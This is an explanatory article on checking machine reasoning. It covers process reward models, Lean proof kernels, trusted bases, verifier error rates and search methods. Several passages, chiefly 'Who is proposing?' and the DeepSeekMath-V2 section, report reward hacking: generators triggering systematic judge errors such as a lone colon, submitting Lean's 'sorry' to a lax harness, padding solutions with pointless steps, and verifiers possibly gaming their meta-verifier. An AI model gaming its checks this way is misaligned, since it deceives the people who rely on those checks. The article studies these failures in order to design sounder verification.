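# Learned Verifiers, Proof Kernels and What Must Be Trusted When Machines Check Reasoning

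## What does it mean to trust a checker of reasoning?

A checker of reasoning is a program that takes an argument, such as a solution to a mathematics problem, and returns a verdict on whether it is right. AI developers need checkers because a language model can produce a convincing argument that is wrong. On hard problems, they have a model, called the *generator*, propose many steps, answers or proofs, and use a checker to keep only the promising ones. This process is called a *search*, and its results are limited by how well the checker sorts good proposals from bad. Checkers are also used in training, where the checker rewards some of the generator's responses and training makes similar responses more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that most open reasoning models now rely on this kind of training.

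Some checkers only compare a final answer with an answer key. To check the reasoning itself, developers have two kinds of tools. A *learned verifier* is a trained model that reads reasoning and scores it. A *formal proof checker* accepts only proofs written in a logical language, and a small program inside it, the *kernel*, checks whether each proof derives its conclusion from stated axioms.

Learned verifiers differ in how much of a solution they score. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes two kinds. An outcome reward model takes a problem and a solution and returns a single yes or no about the final answer. A process reward model (PRM) takes the same input and labels each step "correct" or "incorrect", then gives a verdict on the whole solution. Some PRMs also write a reason before each step's verdict.

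### One claim, two checkers

Take the claim that the sum of two odd numbers is even. A generator might offer this solution, and a PRM might attach these scores (the numbers are illustrative):

| Step | Score |
|---|---|
| 1. Let *m* and *n* be odd. Then *m* = 2*a* + 1 and *n* = 2*b* + 1 for some whole numbers *a* and *b*. | 0.98 |
| 2. Adding them gives *m* + *n* = 2*a* + 2*b* + 2. | 0.97 |
| 3. That equals 2(*a* + *b* + 1), twice a whole number, so *m* + *n* is even. | 0.99 |

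In the standard process reward model that *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) uses as its baseline, a marker follows every step, and the score at the marker is the model's normalised probability of the word "Yes". The model learned to produce these scores from its training data. Someone still has to pick a threshold to turn the scores into verdicts, and the choice is partly a matter of convenience. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* picks whichever threshold gives each model its best results on validation data, while *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, counts any step below 0.5 as incorrect.

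Here is the same claim in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant, meaning software for writing formal proofs and checking them:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) := ∃ k, n = 2 * k
def IsOdd  (n : Nat) := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1

theorem odd_plus_odd {m n : Nat}
    (hm : IsOdd m) (hn : IsOdd n) : IsEven (m + n) :=
  match hm, hn with
  | ⟨a, ha⟩, ⟨b, hb⟩ => ⟨a + b + 1, by omega⟩
```

The first two lines define "even" and "odd" (`Nat` is the type of natural numbers, and `∃` means "there exists"). The theorem's opening, up to the `:=`, is the *formal statement* that *m* + *n* is even, given evidence `hm` that *m* is odd and evidence `hn` that *n* is odd. Everything after that is proof. Evidence that *m* is odd consists of a number *a* and a proof that *m* = 2*a* + 1, and the `match` line splits `hm` and `hn` into these parts. Proving that *m* + *n* is even requires a number whose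 double is *m* + *n*. The proof uses *a* + *b* + 1, the same number as in step 3 above. `omega`, one of Lean's automatic proof-writing routines, proves the remaining arithmetic.

`omega` produces part of the *proof term*, the complete formal object behind the short text. The kernel checks the whole term, so nobody has to trust `omega`. The proof follows a pattern from the *Quantifiers and Equality* chapter of the textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, which proves the matching fact for two even numbers.

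A score of 0.97 on step 2 is an estimate that the step is right, and it deserves as much confidence as the model's record on similar steps supports. The kernel's acceptance means that this exact statement can be derived from these definitions and Lean's axioms. The entry *odd_add_odd* in a library of machine-checked arithmetic shows what such a statement contains once its definitions are unfolded: for all *m* and *n*, if some *a* gives *m* = 2*a* + 1 and some *b* gives *n* = 2*b* + 1, then some *c* gives *m* + *n* = 2*c*. The entry also lists the four earlier facts about addition and multiplication that its proof depends on.

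The difference is clearer with a flawed solution than with a correct one. Suppose the generator writes: "An odd number has the form 2*k* + 1. So the sum is (2*k* + 1) + (2*k* + 1) = 2(2*k* + 1), which is even." The conclusion is true and the algebra is correct, but the argument covers only the case where the two numbers are equal. Each line resembles lines from correct proofs, so a learned verifier could easily score them all highly. Lean would catch the mistake. Unpacking `hm` and `hn` gives two numbers, *a* and *b*, and if the proof offers 2*a* + 1 as half the sum, `omega` fails because the equation it must prove is false whenever *a* and *b* differ.

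A kernel can also accept a theorem that has no content or a proof that isn't instructive. Lean's main mathematical library contains the theorem that the sum of two odd numbers is even, under the name `Odd.add_odd`, and Mathlib's *Even and odd elements in rings* states it for a very general class of number systems. The same page states that in any ring where 2 has a multiplicative inverse, every element is both even and odd. The theorem is therefore true for fractions and has a valid proof, but it has no content there because every fraction is even. Chapov (2024), in *Lean for Discrete mathematics proofs*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, wanted to mirror what a student would write on paper and found a four-line library proof of the theorem too implicit for that.

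Rejection by the kernel carries even less information. It means only that the object it checked is not a proof of the statement, which may still be true.

### Two ways to be wrong

A *false acceptance* happens when a checker passes reasoning that is wrong, and a *false rejection* when it turns down reasoning that is right. Gupta and Joshi define the two rates as conditional probabilities. Write *r*\* = 1 when a response deserves a reward and *r*\* = 0 when it does not, and write *r̃* for the reward that the checker actually gives. Then

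- false acceptance rate: ρ⁺ = P(*r̃* = 1 | *r*\* = 0)
- false rejection rate: ρ⁻ = P(*r̃* = 0 | *r*\* = 1)

The definition of *r*\* depends on whether a correct conclusion is enough to earn a reward or the reasoning must be valid. The flawed proof with a single *k* should be rewarded under the first definition, but rewarding it is a false acceptance under the second.

Checkers differ greatly in how often they accept wrong answers and how often they reject correct ones. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Gupta and Joshi report that a language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of incorrect responses and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based answer checker on the same problems accepted no incorrect responses but rejected 10.4% of correct ones. Learned verifiers can also err mainly towards rejection. One reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, had a false acceptance rate of only 2.0% on its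 calibration data but rejected 39.2% of correct responses.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show how well a checker catches errors. *Hard2Verify* (2025) is a benchmark of step-by-step checking on difficult mathematics. On it, GPT-5 passed 94% of the correct steps and caught 79% of the wrong ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 passed 97.5% of the correct steps but caught only 44% of the wrong ones. Both models date from 2025 and much stronger ones have replaced them, so these percentages are out of date, but the way the benchmark's weaker verifiers failed is still informative. They marked nearly every step correct, so they scored very well on correct steps but gave very little protection against wrong ones.

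### Guide and judge

How much these errors matter depends on how the system uses the verdict. A checker is a *guide* when the system uses its output to choose where to search next, for instance which of fifty half-finished proofs gets more computing time, and a *judge* when its output determines what the system finally accepts.

Suppose a generator gets one problem in ten right (an invented figure) and produces 1,000 solutions. At the MATH-500 rates above, the language-model verifier passes about 84 of the 100 right solutions and about 302 of the 900 wrong ones. About 22% of the 386 solutions it accepts are right.

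This verifier is a very poor final judge, since nearly four in five of the solutions it accepts are wrong, but it is fairly good as a guide to which solutions to check further. It more than doubles the share of right solutions, from 10% to 22%, so a slower and stricter check needs fewer than half as many attempts for each right solution it finds. The drawbacks are that the verifier rejects 16 right solutions and the strict check has to process 302 wrong ones. A bad enough guide could make the search miss every correct proof, but it cannot get a wrong proof accepted as long as a sound judge checks the proofs afterwards. If the final judge is unreliable, no later check catches the wrong proofs it accepts.

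*EngTrace* found this split in a real learned verifier. The best of its three PRMs ranked steps well enough to be a decent basis for deciding what to look at next. Its AUROC was 0.825, which means that a randomly chosen correct step outscored a randomly chosen wrong one about 82% of the time. But when the same PRM flagged a step as wrong in a solution with a correct answer, three flags in four were false. This is probably partly because, as in the example above, solutions with correct answers contain few wrong steps, so even with a modest rate of false alarms, the false flags outnumber the real ones.

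One program can both guide the search for a solution and judge the result. *PRISM* (2026) uses a learned verifier to steer a model's reasoning. The verifier marks each step +1, 0 or −1 and separately marks the final answer as correct or not. The step marks can reorder solutions that have the same final mark, but they cannot override it. Because the same learned model guides and judges, no independent check catches its mistakes. Formal proof checkers can also guide, since a generator can read Lean's error messages and try again. Usually, though, any method that works can guide the search, and the kernel judges the result. In *Lean* (2026), lecture notes from a course on cryptography and machine learning, Freer and Subramanian describe the aim as "a small trusted checker facing potentially untrusted search". They compare a proof term to a cryptographic certificate because finding one may be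 arbitrarily hard and messy, but checking it is routine.

The *trusted base* of an accepted result is everything that must be correct for the result to be right. For the scored solution to the odd-numbers problem, it consists of the whole trained model, the threshold, and the assumption that this solution resembles the ones on which the model does well. For the Lean version, it consists of the kernel, the axioms, the two definitions, the formal statement, and the *harness* (the surrounding software that submits the proof and reports the verdict). The Lean version's trusted base does not include the generator or `omega`.

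Large collaborations already depend on software to check proofs. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than fifty contributors, many of them strangers to one another, settled 22,028,942 questions about whether one algebraic law implies another. Mathematicians usually rely on knowing their co-authors and checking one another's work, which would not have worked at this scale. Instead, contributors submitted Lean proofs, many from automated provers, and the project's software checked each submission.

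Even so, the trusted base was a little larger than "Lean". The Lean proofs directly cover 10,657 implications and 586,925 non-implications. Programs outside Lean derive all the others, for example by chaining implications together, so anyone who relies on the full total relies on those programs as well. (In principle, Bolan and colleagues note, a single theorem inside Lean could cover the whole set.)

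### Who is proposing?

The wrong solutions considered so far have been ordinary mistakes. A careless proposer makes errors without regard to the checker, and the checker catches most of them. But pressure to pass the check pushes a proposer towards wrong solutions that the checker accepts.

Gupta and Joshi's survey distinguishes between random and systematic errors in checkers. An error is random if it depends only on whether the response is right, and systematic if it depends on some feature of the response, such as its format or a keyword. A generator can learn to trigger only systematic errors. The survey cites language-model judges that approved a response consisting only of a colon. Such symbols and stock opening phrases raised the average false acceptance rate of one judge, Llama-3-70B, to 80.6%. A test on ordinary mistakes would not expose this weakness, because even a careless student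 would not submit a colon as an answer. A proof kernel's errors aren't random either. The kernel is deterministic, so an input that exploits a flaw once will exploit it every time.

False acceptances therefore become more dangerous than false rejections once the proposer is optimising. In the experiments of *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), generators exploited verifiers that erred towards acceptance, whereas verifiers that erred towards rejection only diluted the training signal. This suggests leaning towards rejection when forced to choose. The experiments were small, using trained models of at most 4 billion parameters and tasks built from simple rule-based decisions, but the result fits the reasoning above.

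*Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, draws a similar distinction between honest and malicious proofs. The author of an *honest* proof wants it to be valid, though it may contain mistakes and the software that helped write it may have bugs. A *malicious* proof is designed to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system. The manual adds, "This includes un-reviewed AI-generated proofs and programs."

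A language model may have no aim of deceiving anyone, but Freer and Subramanian argue that the same checks apply because it will find workarounds that make its code compile, sound or not. Their simplest example is `sorry`, a Lean placeholder that "proves any theorem", according to the tutorial Learn X in Y Minutes. If `sorry` replaces everything after the `:=` in the odd-numbers theorem, Lean still compiles the file, with a warning. A harness that looks only for errors would record a success. A human beginner types `sorry` as a reminder to come back later, but a generator whose reward depends on that harness has an incentive to stop there. Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, writes that "Reinforcement learning agents will exploit every shortcut" in his slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*.

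How much checking a proof needs depends on whether it might be malicious. The Lean Language Reference says that for everyday honest work, it is enough to rely on the check marks that Lean's editor displays beside a proved theorem. Relying on them means trusting the authors of every imported library to be honest. For a proof that might be malicious, the manual recommends always using a separate tool, comparator, which checks the submission against a statement written beforehand in a trusted environment. An earlier version of the manual listed proof marketplaces and high-reward competitions as the situations risky enough to need comparator, and the current version adds unaligned AI.

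## How does a learned verifier score steps and guide a search?

Developers need many solutions to train a process reward model, with every step labeled, usually "right" or "wrong". The labels come from people, sampled continuations of the solution, or stronger models, and their source affects what the trained model's scores mean.

### Where step labels come from

For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people read solutions written by a version of GPT-4 and mark each step positive, negative or neutral. A positive step had to be correct and make progress, while a valid step that made no progress was neutral. The dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Because labelling time was limited, the team mostly showed labellers wrong solutions that the current process reward model (PRM) rated highly. These were useful because the PRM must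 have misjudged at least one step in each. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made training about 2.6 times as data-efficient.

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced human labelers with an automatic calculation. To label a step, a model called the completer writes *N* continuations from that point, and a program compares each final answer with the known correct answer. The *soft label* is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. The *hard label* is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. If three of eight continuations succeed, the soft label is 3/8 = 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

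This takes little human effort, but it measures whether the right answer is still within reach, not whether the step is right. A completer can recover from a wrong step or make a mistake after a good one. The third method is to have a stronger model read the solution and mark the steps. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained PRMs on all three kinds of label and tested them in two ways. In one test, *ProcessBench* (2024), each PRM had to find the first wrong step in a solution. In the other, each PRM chose one of eight solutions to a problem and was scored only on whether the final answer was correct.

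| Source of labels | Training samples | Finding the first wrong step (ProcessBench score) | Right answers when choosing from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Stronger model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The two tests rank the methods in opposite orders. Labels from continuations predict final answers, so they help slightly in a test of final answers and do badly at locating errors. The differences in the last column are small, and taking the most common of the eight answers did better than all three methods, at 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues improved the results from continuation labels by keeping only the solutions where the stronger model and the continuations agreed on the location of the error. This left about 40% of the data, and a PRM trained on it did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained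 on all of the stronger model's labels.

More recent work tries to avoid the need for step labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) distils a language model's own ability to judge steps into a PRM. This PRM scores 8 to 14 points higher on the parts of ProcessBench than the same kind of model prompted to judge.

### The training loss

Write *y*ᵢ for the label of step *i* (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and *r*ᵢ for the PRM's score, a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model to make the cross-entropy loss as small as possible:

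loss = −Σᵢ [ *y*ᵢ log *r*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *r*ᵢ) ]

Only one of the two terms applies to each step. A score of 0.97 adds −log 0.97, or about 0.03, to the loss if the step is right, and −log 0.03, or about 3.5, if it is wrong. Because the second loss is over a hundred times the first, a model that can't tell whether a step is right does best by giving a middling score. But the loss compares scores with labels, which may not measure whether a step is right. If a mistaken step has a hard label of 1 because one continuation in eight recovered from it, training pushes its score up.

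### One score for a whole solution

A search usually has to compare whole solutions, so something must turn a list of step scores into a single number. Three common rules are to take the last score, the lowest score, or the product of all of them. Here are three solutions to one problem, with invented scores:

| Solution | Step scores | Last | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | **0.95** | 0.74 |
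| B | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | **0.81** |
| C | 0.99, 0.60, 0.99 | **0.99** | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Each rule ranks a different candidate first. Scoring by the last step ranks C first, despite its doubtful middle. Scoring by the minimum ranks A first because it has no weak step, and scoring by the product ranks B first, mainly because it is short.

Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores to get the probability that every step is right, which treats each score as the chance that a step is right given that the earlier ones are. They noted that the product is slightly biased against long solutions, but the choice made little difference in their results, with the product leading to 78.2% right answers and the minimum to 77.6%. The choice matters more when the training labels come from continuations. Each score is then already a forecast for the whole solution, so multiplying the scores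 counts the same uncertainty several times. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for PRMs trained this way, while the product and the minimum did better for PRMs trained on labels from people or from a stronger model.

Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, held the solutions and step scores fixed and changed only the rule for combining the scores, comparing the product with the geometric mean. The geometric mean corrects for length by taking the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores. With a PRM from Alibaba's Qwen family and 32 solutions to choose from, the two rules selected different solutions on 216 of 500 competition problems. Yet the number of correct answers was almost the same, at 372 with the product and 369 with the geometric mean. Counting correct answers would therefore miss nearly all of this disagreement about which reasoning to present.

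Another problem with the product is that deleting a step, even a necessary one, can't lower it if the other scores stay the same, because no score exceeds 1. Zheng deleted a necessary step from one solution and added the shortened version to the candidates. Averaged over seven scoring models and two benchmarks, this changed the selected solution 9.6 percentage points more often under the product than under the geometric mean, though the gap for the Qwen PRM was only one or two points.

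### Three ways to search

The simplest search is *best-of-N*. The generator writes *N* complete solutions, the verifier scores every step, one of the rules above combines each solution's step scores into a total, and the system returns the solution with the highest total. The scores are used only for this final choice, so the system relies on the verifier alone unless something else checks the chosen solution. Lightman and colleagues used this method with *N* = 1,860 to get the 78.2% above. Their PRM beat both an outcome reward model and a majority vote, and its lead grew with *N*.

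A variant combines scores with voting. It groups the solutions by final answer, adds up the scores in each group and returns the answer with the largest sum. *Math-Shepherd* tested this on competition problems, with 256 solutions per problem from a 67-billion-parameter generator. The variant answered 48.1% of the problems correctly, compared with 47.0% for picking the single best-scoring solution and 45.4% for a plain majority vote.

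Best-of-N uses as much computing time on a solution that fails at step 2 as on one that succeeds. Step scores let a search intervene earlier. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) names beam search and Monte Carlo tree search as two algorithms that use step scores this way.

*Beam search* keeps a fixed number of unfinished solutions, say four. The generator proposes several next steps for each, perhaps five, which makes 20 candidates. The PRM scores the candidates, the system keeps the best four, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete. The scores guide the search at every step, and the system often uses scores again at the end to choose among the finished solutions.

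Discarding is permanent, so one bad score can lose a good line of reasoning, and searching through more candidates gives a wrong step more chances to outscore a correct one. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the PRM from *Math-Shepherd* gave 0.85 to a step with a calculation error and 0.76 to a correct alternative. When the researchers scored each step repeatedly with random parts of the PRM switched off, the scores had a variance of 0.032 for the wrong step and 0.001 for the correct one. They treat this instability as a warning sign, and their search method runs extra evaluations on promising steps with unstable scores.

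*Monte Carlo tree search* can return to a line of reasoning that it left earlier. It stores all partial solutions in a tree, where each branch is a possible next step, and repeats four operations:

1. **Select.** Starting from the problem, follow the branch with the highest value of *Q* + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*) until reaching the edge of the tree. *Q* is the average score found along that branch so far, *n* is the number of visits to the branch, *N* is the number of visits to its parent, and *c* sets how much the search favours neglected branches.
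2. **Expand.** The generator proposes new steps from that point.
3. **Evaluate.** The PRM scores a new step. (Some versions instead finish the solution and check its answer.)
4. **Back up.** The system adds this score to the averages of all the branches on the path.

Suppose a point in the tree has had ten visits, eight to branch X, which averages 0.80, and two to branch Y, which averages 0.70. With *c* = 0.5, X gets 0.80 + 0.27 = 1.07 and Y gets 0.70 + 0.54 = 1.24, so the search tries Y next. The search uses the verifier's score directly in the third operation, and that score then affects every later selection through the averages. When the budget runs out, the system returns a finished solution, typically from the branch with the most visits or the best average.

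### Verifiers that write before they score

The PRMs described so far read a step and immediately output a score. A *generative* verifier writes a critique before giving its verdict, which lets it use more computation on a hard step. A person can also read the critique and disagree with it.

*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent learned verifier. To judge each step, the model receives the problem, the earlier steps with its own verdicts on them, and the later steps. It then writes about whether the step fits what came before, whether the later steps use it properly, whether it still helps solve the problem, and whether it is correct in itself. The text ends with a marker for "correct" or "incorrect", which a program reads.

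Seeing later steps helps because good solutions sometimes contain detours that look like errors until a later step returns to them. The model misplaced the first error in 37.6% of cases without the later steps and in 15.7% with them. But this design takes a lot of compute in a beam search. No later steps exist yet when the search chooses the next step, so the generator has to complete every candidate before the verifier can score it.

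### DeepSeekMath-V2

A proof often has no final answer to compare with a key, so its steps cannot be labeled by checking whether continuations from them reach the right answer. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a system from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to check complete proofs in ordinary language, then used it to train a proof generator.

Researchers collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs, had a model attempt them, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample of the attempts. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. They then used reinforcement learning to train a verifier that reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds, and then grades the proof. If the output follows the required format, the verifier's reward is 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|,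 where *s* is the experts' grade and *s*′ is the verifier's.

A verifier could get this reward by grading a bad proof 0, as the experts did, while justifying the grade with faults that don't exist. The team therefore had experts grade the verifier's critiques too, and trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to do the same. It checks whether the alleged faults are real and whether they justify the grade. The verifier's reward is multiplied by the meta-verifier's mark for the critique, so a correct grade with invented reasons gets little reward. The average mark for critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grades stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier gave those marks, so part of the rise may come from the verifier learning to write critiques that the meta-verifier marks highly, even if they are no more accurate.

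The generator has to write a proof and then grade it. Its reward is

*R* = 0.76 × (verifier's grade of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment),

again provided that the format is right. The second part is high when the self-assigned grade is close to the verifier's grade and the meta-verification mark for the written self-assessment is good. Take a self-assessment with full marks for its reasoning. A flawless proof with a self-assigned 1 earns the maximum of 1. A worthless proof with an honest 0 earns 0.24, and a worthless proof with a self-assigned 1 earns nothing. Admitting failure pays better than bluffing, and repairing the proof pays best.

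As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, and the verifier needs new training examples. To label each new proof, the team starts by generating many independent critiques of it. When a critique reports a fault, the team runs meta-verification several times and takes a vote on whether the fault is real. If enough of the critiques that give the lowest grade are upheld, the proof gets that grade. If no reported fault is upheld, it gets 1. The team discards unclear cases or passes them to experts. This process replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and the team reports that the labels agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks.

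For the hardest problems, the final model also runs a search in which it is both generator and verifier. It writes 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each. It keeps the 64 proofs with the best average grades and selects eight critiques of each, preferably ones that report faults. It then writes a revised proof from each pairing of a proof with one of its critiques. The cycle runs up to 16 times, or until a proof passes all 64 checks.

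With this search, the model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's scores. When the model failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real gaps in its proof.

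Passing 64 checks is strong evidence against a fault that the verifier sometimes detects. Even if each check independently misses the fault 90% of the time, the chance that all 64 miss it is about 0.1%. But all 64 checks come from the same model, and passing them is no evidence against a fault that the model never detects.

Designers of later proof graders face a similar choice about how to combine several verdicts. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared panels that must be unanimous with panels that decide by majority. Requiring unanimity made acceptances more reliable, while majority voting accepted more of the good proofs. The study also found that the best cheap open-weight models (models that anyone can download) matched frontier models on pass/fail decisions at 1–10% of the cost.

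It is less settled how to evaluate the graders themselves. *QED-Nano* (2026), which trains a small model to write proofs, tested candidate graders on 438 solutions marked by humans. A second test, closer to its training problems, used marks from Gemini 3 Pro as the reference, after the paper found these marks consistent with human judgement. The second test measures agreement with another learned verifier, so it can't expose a mistake that both the candidate grader and Gemini make.

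### How accurate are learned verifiers?

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBENCH*, a benchmark of 6,216 samples with 83,456 step labels. They had GPT-4o insert particular kinds of error, such as contradictions, missing conditions and circular arguments, into correct solutions from PRM800K. Redundant steps also count as errors. One small category contains only correct alternative solutions, to catch verifiers that reject anything unfamiliar. Volunteers checked a tenth of the samples and found more than 92% of the modifications correct and reasonable. The benchmark score averages two F1 scores, one for detecting wrong steps and one for recognising right ones. An F1 score is high only if a verifier finds most of the steps it is looking for and raises few false alarms.

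*ProcessBench* has 3,400 cases and asks for the first wrong step, or for confirmation that there is none. As *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) explains, its score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on correct ones. A verifier that approves everything gets zero. The figures below come from *PRMBENCH*, *GPRM* and Zhang and colleagues' study of step labels:

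| Checker | Year | PRMBench | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2025 | 83.8 | – |
| GPRM-14B (generative PRM) | 2026 | 74.6 | 75.8 |
| o1-mini (general model, prompted) | 2024 | 68.8 | 87.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking (general model, prompted) | 2024 | 68.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 2025 | 68.2 | 78.3 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 2023 | 47.0 | 31.5 |

When PRMBench appeared in early 2025, the best models were 15 points behind people. GPRM has closed about 40% of that gap. However, its second training stage used examples from PRM800K, the source of PRMBench's solutions, and *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* excludes models trained on PRM800K from its PRMBench comparison for this reason. The overlap probably explains little of the gain, since the smaller version of GPRM scored 72.9 before that stage and 73.9 after it. Differences of about a point are weak evidence anyway, since *GPRM*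 lists Gemini 2.0 Thinking at 70.3 and *PRMBENCH* lists it at 68.8.

On ProcessBench, a general reasoning model from 2024 still beats the specialised PRMs. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 200 cases from the benchmark's two easier parts. Given a reference solution, the model located 85 of 100 errors exactly and passed 97 of 100 correct solutions, which is roughly o1-mini's level on the same two parts. It came within one step of the error in 94 of the 100 flawed solutions, so some of the 15 misses may be disagreements about where an error begins.

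Like the weak verifiers on *Hard2Verify*, the weaker PRMs tend to accept wrong steps. ReasonEval-7B, for example, recognised 95.5% of the right steps in PRMBench but only 21.2% of the wrong ones. A PRM that judges steps poorly can apparently still help choose right answers. Across seven PRMs, Song and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.05) between PRMBench score and accuracy in best-of-8 selection. Math-Shepherd-7B scored below the 50 points expected from random guessing on PRMBench, yet it chose answers slightly better than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scored much higher.

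Checking only the final answer lets through solutions with wrong steps, most often on hard problems. Among the *ProcessBench* solutions that reach the right answer, 3.5% contain a wrong step on grade-school problems, and 51.8% do on the olympiad-level problems that make up the hardest part.

### The case for learned verifiers

Most of the reasoning that people want checked is in ordinary language, and a learned verifier can read it without anyone first translating the problem, definitions and argument into a formal language. Learned verifiers can also generalize to some extent. Lightman and colleagues' PRM was trained only on mathematics problems, yet its choices on recent physics, chemistry, calculus and competition questions were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 61.3% for majority voting.

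Another advantage of learned verifiers is partial credit. A kernel rejects both a proof with one small gap and a nonsensical one, while DeepSeek's verifier gives the first 0.5 and the second 0, and describes the gap. Beam search and tree search depend on such distinctions because they rank unfinished arguments. A kernel also doesn't measure progress, so it accepts a valid step that leads nowhere, which Lightman and colleagues' labellers would have marked as neutral. Training a generator on step scores is riskier than using them to guide a search. Gao and colleagues found that generators can learn to raise their scores by adding pointless steps.

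Learned verifiers also work on subjects that have no formal library. *Theoria* (2026) checks written reasoning on expert-level questions from mathematics, science and the humanities, and certifies an answer only if the reasoning holds up. It certified 105 of 185 answers, and 96 of the 105 (91.4%) were right under strict grading. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), models judged the work of AI agents against 2,586 written criteria, covering both the results and how the agents reached them. The best combination, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, had an F1 score of 0.96 out of 1.

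Verifiers perform less well in medicine. On *MedPRMBench* (2026), which applies PRMBench's scoring method to medical reasoning, GPT-5.4 led the prompted models with 75.4. A publicly released PRM made for medicine scored only 56.1 because it flagged many correct steps, though it caught 83.8% of the wrong ones. Verifiers at this level can point a doctor to doubtful steps, but they aren't reliable enough to replace the doctor's own check.

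## When does searching for a high score select wrong reasoning?

Suppose a developer has finished training both the generator and the learned verifier, and the only thing that still changes is how many candidates the system examines. More search makes it more likely that a right solution turns up, but it also gives more wrong solutions a chance to get past the verifier. (Training the generator against the verifier adds a further danger, because the generator then learns what scores well.)

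### What share of accepted solutions is right?

Write *p* for the share of candidates that are right, *t* for the probability that a right candidate passes, and *f* for the false acceptance rate, the probability that a wrong candidate passes. Out of all candidates, a share *pt* is right and passes, and a share (1 − *p*)*f* is wrong and passes. So

share of accepted solutions that are right = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

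The 22% in the earlier MATH-500 example comes from this formula, with *p* = 0.1, *t* = 0.838 and *f* = 0.336. Here are more values, all with *t* = 0.9:

| Right candidates, *p* | *f* = 0.1 | *f* = 0.01 | *f* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 69% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 48% | 90% |
| 0.001 | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |

The verifier's acceptance multiplies the odds that a candidate is right by *t*/*f*, which is 9 in the first column. On a problem with *p* = 0.2, the odds go from 1:4 to 9:4. On a problem with *p* = 0.01, they go from 1:99 to 1:11, so most accepted solutions are still wrong, even though the verifier is equally good in both cases. People most want a long search on hard problems, where *p* is smallest.

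### Sampling until something passes

The simplest search draws one candidate after another and returns the first that passes. Each attempt has three possible outcomes: a right candidate passes, a wrong candidate passes, or nothing passes and the system tries again. A new attempt faces the same probabilities as the last one, so retrying doesn't change the balance between right and wrong acceptances. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact chance of returning a right solution within *N* attempts:

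(*pt* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ), where *s* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*

The second factor is the chance that anything passes at all, and it rises towards 1 as *N* grows. The first factor is the share from the table above, and *N* doesn't appear in it. That share is therefore a ceiling. For a hard problem with *p* = 0.01 and *t* = 0.9:

| Attempts allowed | Returns a right solution, *f* = 0.1 | Returns a wrong solution, *f* = 0.1 | Returns a right solution, *f* = 0 |
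|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 9.9% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 5.7% | 62.4% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 8.3% | 91.7% | 59.5% |
| 500 | 8.3% | 91.7% | 98.9% |

With *f* = 0.1, the extra attempts mostly turn "no answer" into a wrong answer. If the verifier never accepts a wrong solution (*f* = 0), the ceiling on accuracy disappears. False rejections then only add computing time, as long as some right solutions pass. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) count proof checkers as verifiers of this kind and treat unit tests and language-model judges as imperfect.

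A small *f* does little harm in a short search. Iyengar shows that, over *N* attempts, using an imperfect verifier instead of one with *f* = 0 lowers the chance of success by at most *N* × *f*. With *f* = 0.001 and ten attempts, that is at most one percentage point. Over 10,000 attempts, the same verifier could lower the chance of success far more.

### Why later acceptances are worse

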